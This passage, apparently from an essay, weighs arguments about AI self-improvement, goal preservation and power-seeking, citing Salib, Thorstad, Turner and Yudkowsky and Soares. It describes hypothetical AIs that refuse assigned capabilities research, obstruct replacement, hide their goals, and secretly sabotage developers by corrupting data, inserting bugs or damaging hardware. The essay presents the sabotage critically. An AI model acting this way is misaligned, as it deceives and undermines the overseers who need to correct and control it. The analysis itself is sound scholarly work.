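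Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization* and have seen it in simple systems. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When researchers put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value keys for their own sake.

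The first machine could avoid the problem by copying its real goal into the successor, but it would have to find that goal first. In today's neural networks, whatever corresponds to a goal is spread over billions of parameters, and people don't know how to read it. Salib expects an AI to have much the same difficulty. Replying to readers on the AI Alignment Forum as petersalib, he argued that editing its own code wouldn't help either, because an AI whose goals had changed would not want to change them back. Another forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, makes the same argument.

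### Two convergent means in conflict

Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals includes both cognitive enhancement and preserving one's current final goals. Salib's argument relies on a conflict between these two, so it applies to a perfect expected utility maximizer as well as to an agent with inconsistent preferences. Whether either would choose enhancement depends on the size of the gain and the risk of losing its final goals.

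Suppose a machine will make 100 paperclips if it isn't upgraded. An improved version would make 110 if it kept the goal and none if it didn't. If the machine's utility is the number of paperclips, it should upgrade only if the chance of keeping the goal is above 91%. But if the improved version would make 100,000, any chance above 0.1% is enough. The risk of losing the goal therefore deters small upgrades much more than enormous ones. This is a difficulty for Salib's argument, because an intelligence explosion offers enormous gains.

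He can reply that the machine could also wait. If it has a 10% chance of keeping its goal today and would have a 90% chance after working on the problem for a year, then improving now is worth 10,000 paperclips and waiting is worth about 90,000. Salib does in fact predict a pause and not a permanent refusal. His reasoning depends on the order in which AIs acquire three abilities:

- recognizing that a more capable AI might have different goals
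- improving AI beyond the current state of the art
- making sure that an improved AI keeps the goals its creator wants

Salib expects AIs to learn first to understand why a smarter AI might be dangerous, then to improve the best existing AI, and last to guarantee the improved AI's goals. He ranks these abilities from easiest to hardest, since most people have the first, few have the second, and nobody has the third. An AI at roughly human level would therefore see the danger before it could guarantee a smarter AI's goals. Salib predicts that progress will level off at that point, "at least if AIs have their way".

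If AIs learned to control a successor's goals before they learned to improve AI, they could improve themselves without this worry. But Salib thinks that order is likely only if controlling goals is the easier problem, and in that case people should be able to solve it too.

### Replies to Salib

Waiting makes sense only if the machine expects to survive the wait. In the example above, a 95% chance that developers will replace the machine within the year reduces the value of waiting from 90,000 paperclips to 4,500. Improving now is worth 10,000, so the machine should take the risk. Salib notes that developers are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. He treats this as a reason for AIs to obstruct human progress, but it is equally a reason for them to improve themselves sooner.

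Some upgrades also look much safer than training a successor, such as running on faster hardware, gathering better information or building narrow tools. Salib accepts that better hardware is relatively low-risk, but he expects it to be limited and easier for people to notice, since the AI might need to build a chip factory. He adds that a mind running at enormous speed could develop new priorities. That may be true, but an AI running only ten times faster could use the extra time to work out how to make the next upgrade safe. Salib's argument is strongest against improvements whose effects on an AI's goals are hardest to predict.

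The refusal also has to hold for many AIs at once. If 99 out of 100 AIs decline to build a successor, the remaining one can still build it. Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than people do because they could show each other their code, some would be exact copies, and there might be very few of them at first. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, similarly hopes AI systems might be able to stop where people can't. But an AI could also reason, as people at AI companies do, that refusing is pointless if a competitor's AI will go ahead.

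Salib even suggests that a few AIs might stop people from making further progress by corrupting research data, adding bugs to code or damaging hardware. That would slow an intelligence explosion, but it isn't reassuring, because the AIs would be deceiving and sabotaging their developers to protect their own goals.

Finally, people might improve AI themselves. In a footnote, Salib says they might do so by using narrow AI systems that have no awareness of their situation. He calls this a serious danger but sets it aside, saying it isn't self-improvement in the sense he means, because he is answering the classic argument about rational machines pursuing their goals. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen even if he is right about what such machines would aim to do.

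### Two arguments with two points of contact

Philosophers have recently treated the two beliefs as parts of separate arguments. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), reviewed the case for catastrophic risk under two headings, the "Problem of Power-Seeking" and the "Singularity Hypothesis". The first is the worry that AI systems will seek power in pursuit of their goals, obtain it and cause a catastrophe. The second is the claim that AI will improve rapidly and recursively once it can contribute to AI research.

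The maximizer and intelligence-explosion arguments could meet in two places. A misaligned AI might start an intelligence explosion because improving itself would serve its goals. People might also start one and end up with extremely capable AI systems that have harmful goals. An explosion could therefore result from power-seeking or lead to it, and only the first case relies on a self-improvement drive.

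Each argument can also be made without the other. Bales and colleagues describe two ways besides superhuman ability that AIs could gain power, neither of which requires an intelligence explosion. Software is easy to copy, so AIs could become very numerous and cooperate. People could also hand over power voluntarily, for instance by letting AI control military drones.

The power-seeking argument doesn't require expected utility maximizers either. The first reason Bales and colleagues give for expecting AI systems to have goals is that systems with goals are useful for complicated tasks. Developers might build such systems on purpose, or goals might emerge in training because they help a system perform well. Bales and colleagues discuss coherence arguments as another reason.

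On the explosion itself, Bales and colleagues raise a question that earlier writers had mostly passed over: whether intelligence is the kind of quantity that can grow in proportion to anything. Chalmers' proportionality thesis needs something like

$$C = aI$$

where $I$ is intelligence, $C$ is the capacity to design intelligent systems, and $a$ is a positive constant. This makes sense only if some systems can be, say, 10% more intelligent than others, and not merely higher in a ranking. Imagine four generations of AI, each better than the last. If all we know is their order, we can label them 1, 2, 3, 4 or 1, 2, 4, 8. The first set of labels suggests steady progress and the second an explosion, but they describe the same four machines.

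Researchers can avoid this problem by using measurable quantities, such as the time needed to complete a research task, but they then have to show that gains on that measure lead to further gains. Thorstad's earlier criticism of the singularity hypothesis, which doesn't address machines' goals, concentrates on this kind of evidence. As Bales and colleagues summarize it, he argues that Chalmers gives too little support for the proportionality thesis, and that Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to remain easy to improve are either unconvincing or don't lead to an explosion.

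Bales and colleagues are somewhat more sympathetic to the thesis, pointing out that a 10% gain in intelligence could lead to a 10% gain in design ability slowly and indirectly, for example by giving human engineers ideas for a different system. The thesis also needs to hold only until AI is far beyond human level. They are right that this makes the thesis easier to believe, but it also makes the conclusion less dramatic, since gains that take years of trial and error don't produce a takeoff in days.

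### From useful to pursued

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, criticizes the power-seeking argument and says little about takeoff. He works from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which has six premises about the period up to 2070: (1) people will be able to build powerful AI agents; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive; (4) some misaligned agents will seek power over people; (5) this will grow into the complete disempowerment of humanity; and (6) the result will be an existential catastrophe. No premise mentions recursive self-improvement, though an intelligence explosion would be one way for the AIs to become powerful enough to disempower humanity.

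Thorstad's target is instrumental convergence. He separates three claims that writers often run together:

- Certain means, such as power, would help with a wide range of final goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
- They are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently, if they succeed.

Thorstad says money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Knowing that something is useful to an agent isn't enough to predict how much else the agent will give up for it.

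The same gap appears in the argument for a self-improvement drive, although Thorstad doesn't focus on it. A program that manages a company's accounts might do better if it were more intelligent. But its goals might also include finishing on time, staying within budget and obeying a rule against changing its own code, so it might not try to become more intelligent.

This objection differs from Salib's, in which a paperclip machine with one goal holds back because it may lose that goal. The accounting program has several goals, and would hold back even if it were certain that they would survive. It could still be an expected utility maximizer, because its utility function can include deadlines and rules. The step from "useful" to "pursued" depends on a maximizer whose utility function leaves out nearly everything that would count against seizing power. Thorstad notes that many arguments for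 this step assume that AIs optimize goals in something like the expected-utility sense, but he doesn't pursue that objection.

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that power-seeking is the normal case. The best-known theorems, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, are about how many outcomes remain available to an agent. In a simplified example, a robot can switch itself off, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can choose between two others. Suppose the three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3, in some order. Of the six possible orders, the robot does best by switching itself off in two and by entering the room in four.

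Turner and colleagues define power roughly as how well an agent can expect to do from a given position, averaged over the things it might value. In the example, being switched off scores 2 on average, while the room scores about 2.7 because the robot can pick the better of two outcomes. Thorstad points out that power in this sense could equally help a robot that wanted to look after people.

He also questions what the counting shows. He imagines adding a "Dreamland", a large set of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland adds ten outcomes to the three in the example, a Dreamland outcome is the best in ten of every thirteen cases. By the same reasoning, most robots should enter Dreamland. If that is right, developers have an easy way to make AIs harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible robot would see all those states as nearly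 the same, counting outcomes is weak evidence about whether the robot would resist being switched off.

Like Garfinkel's point about airplane windows, this is a good objection to treating every possible set of values as equally likely, because training doesn't assign values at random. Thorstad's argument that training will avoid disastrous values is less convincing. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that a model can recognize an obviously terrible plan when someone describes it, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do while pursuing a difficult task on its own. Thorstad also acknowledges that a misaligned AI might have reason to hide its goals.

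### Developers run the loop

While philosophers debated whether machines would want to improve themselves, AI companies were planning to assign them that work. Manheim describes company roadmaps in which AI systems take over the main tasks of researching and building superhuman AI, and he expects people to lose the ability to make many key decisions as a result. Researchers now use the term "recursive self-improvement" broadly enough to cover this. For example, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies it to the whole range from humans doing nearly all the work to AI doing most of it.

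At least at first, developers would choose the task, pay for the computers and decide what to do with the results. The AI systems would need no drive of their own, just as Solomonoff's 1985 equations needed none. Bales and colleagues expect the human motive to be hard to remove, because companies and governments have strong commercial and military reasons to continue, and any halt would probably be local and temporary.

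Salib's argument gives AIs a reason to refuse such work, but his prediction is about roughly human-level AIs that can act on their own preferences. A less capable system that did the research it was given wouldn't refute it. He says that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI should fear a more capable one, but a system that can state the argument may not act on it. It might have no lasting goals to protect, or it might not connect its goals with the work. AI could still speed up AI research before anyone has settled what such systems prefer.

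These plans aren't evidence of why anyone writing before 2014 believed in an intelligence explosion. They resemble Good's and Solomonoff's accounts because both men imagined people using machines to do research. If developers supply the motive for improvement, an explosion doesn't need the self-improvement drive that Omohundro described, but that doesn't change what he argued in 2008 or show which belief he held first.

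### Coherence without self-modification

Some new evidence supports the maximizer belief. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in text, then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. Larger models' choices fitted such utilities better and were less often circular. Their choices between uncertain prospects also fitted expected utility theory more closely. The test checks only whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, regardless of what the model prefers.

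The result goes against the view that coherence is a theorist's idealization with no connection to real systems. The models became coherent as developers made them larger and trained them, whereas Omohundro predicted that systems would find and remove their own irrational preferences. The outcome is closer to Grace's suggestion that training might correct such preferences. If the trend continues, AI could come to resemble an expected utility maximizer without rewriting itself, so belief in that resemblance would not depend on recursive self-improvement.

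A model that answers questions consistently may not act consistently. It could learn a stable ranking of outcomes from human writing and never act to bring about the top-ranked one. Shah's objection in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* also applies here, because a utility function that fits a set of choices need not describe a goal that the system pursues in the world.

### What Yudkowsky and Soares require

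Yudkowsky returned to the case for catastrophe in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), which he wrote with Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. In the book's online supplement, on a page called *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, they say that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with almost anything one might want. Omohundro's 2008 argument begins with the same step, and both versions require only that the AI wants something.

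They use the claim to answer people who hope that a smarter AI will correct its own bad values. They reply that an AI might well want to change itself, but not necessarily in ways we would like, just as a serial killer would not become kinder by becoming more intelligent and disciplined. This argument doesn't depend on how quickly the AI improves or on whether its preferences fit a utility function.

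The book's main scenario allows for Salib's problem. Its fictional AI, Sable, becomes dangerously capable before it has worked out how to keep its own goals in a smarter successor. An AI that is wary of improving itself can therefore still be a threat if it is already capable enough to act against people. This makes Salib's argument less reassuring than it might seem, though it also makes the AI's abilities before any self-improvement much more important.

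According to a Lawfare review, the book's thesis depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. This is the reviewers' list, not the book's own statement of its premises. Still, none of the questions is about whether an AI would maximize expected utility, and one could answer all three pessimistically without expecting a takeoff in days. The last question includes what earlier AIs, companies and governments might do in the meantime, which tends to get less attention when the focus is on a single system.

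The Sable scenario shows that by 2025 Yudkowsky could describe a dangerous AI that had not yet redesigned itself. It is not evidence that the expectation of a fast local takeoff mattered less to him in 2008, when he said his plans depended on it.
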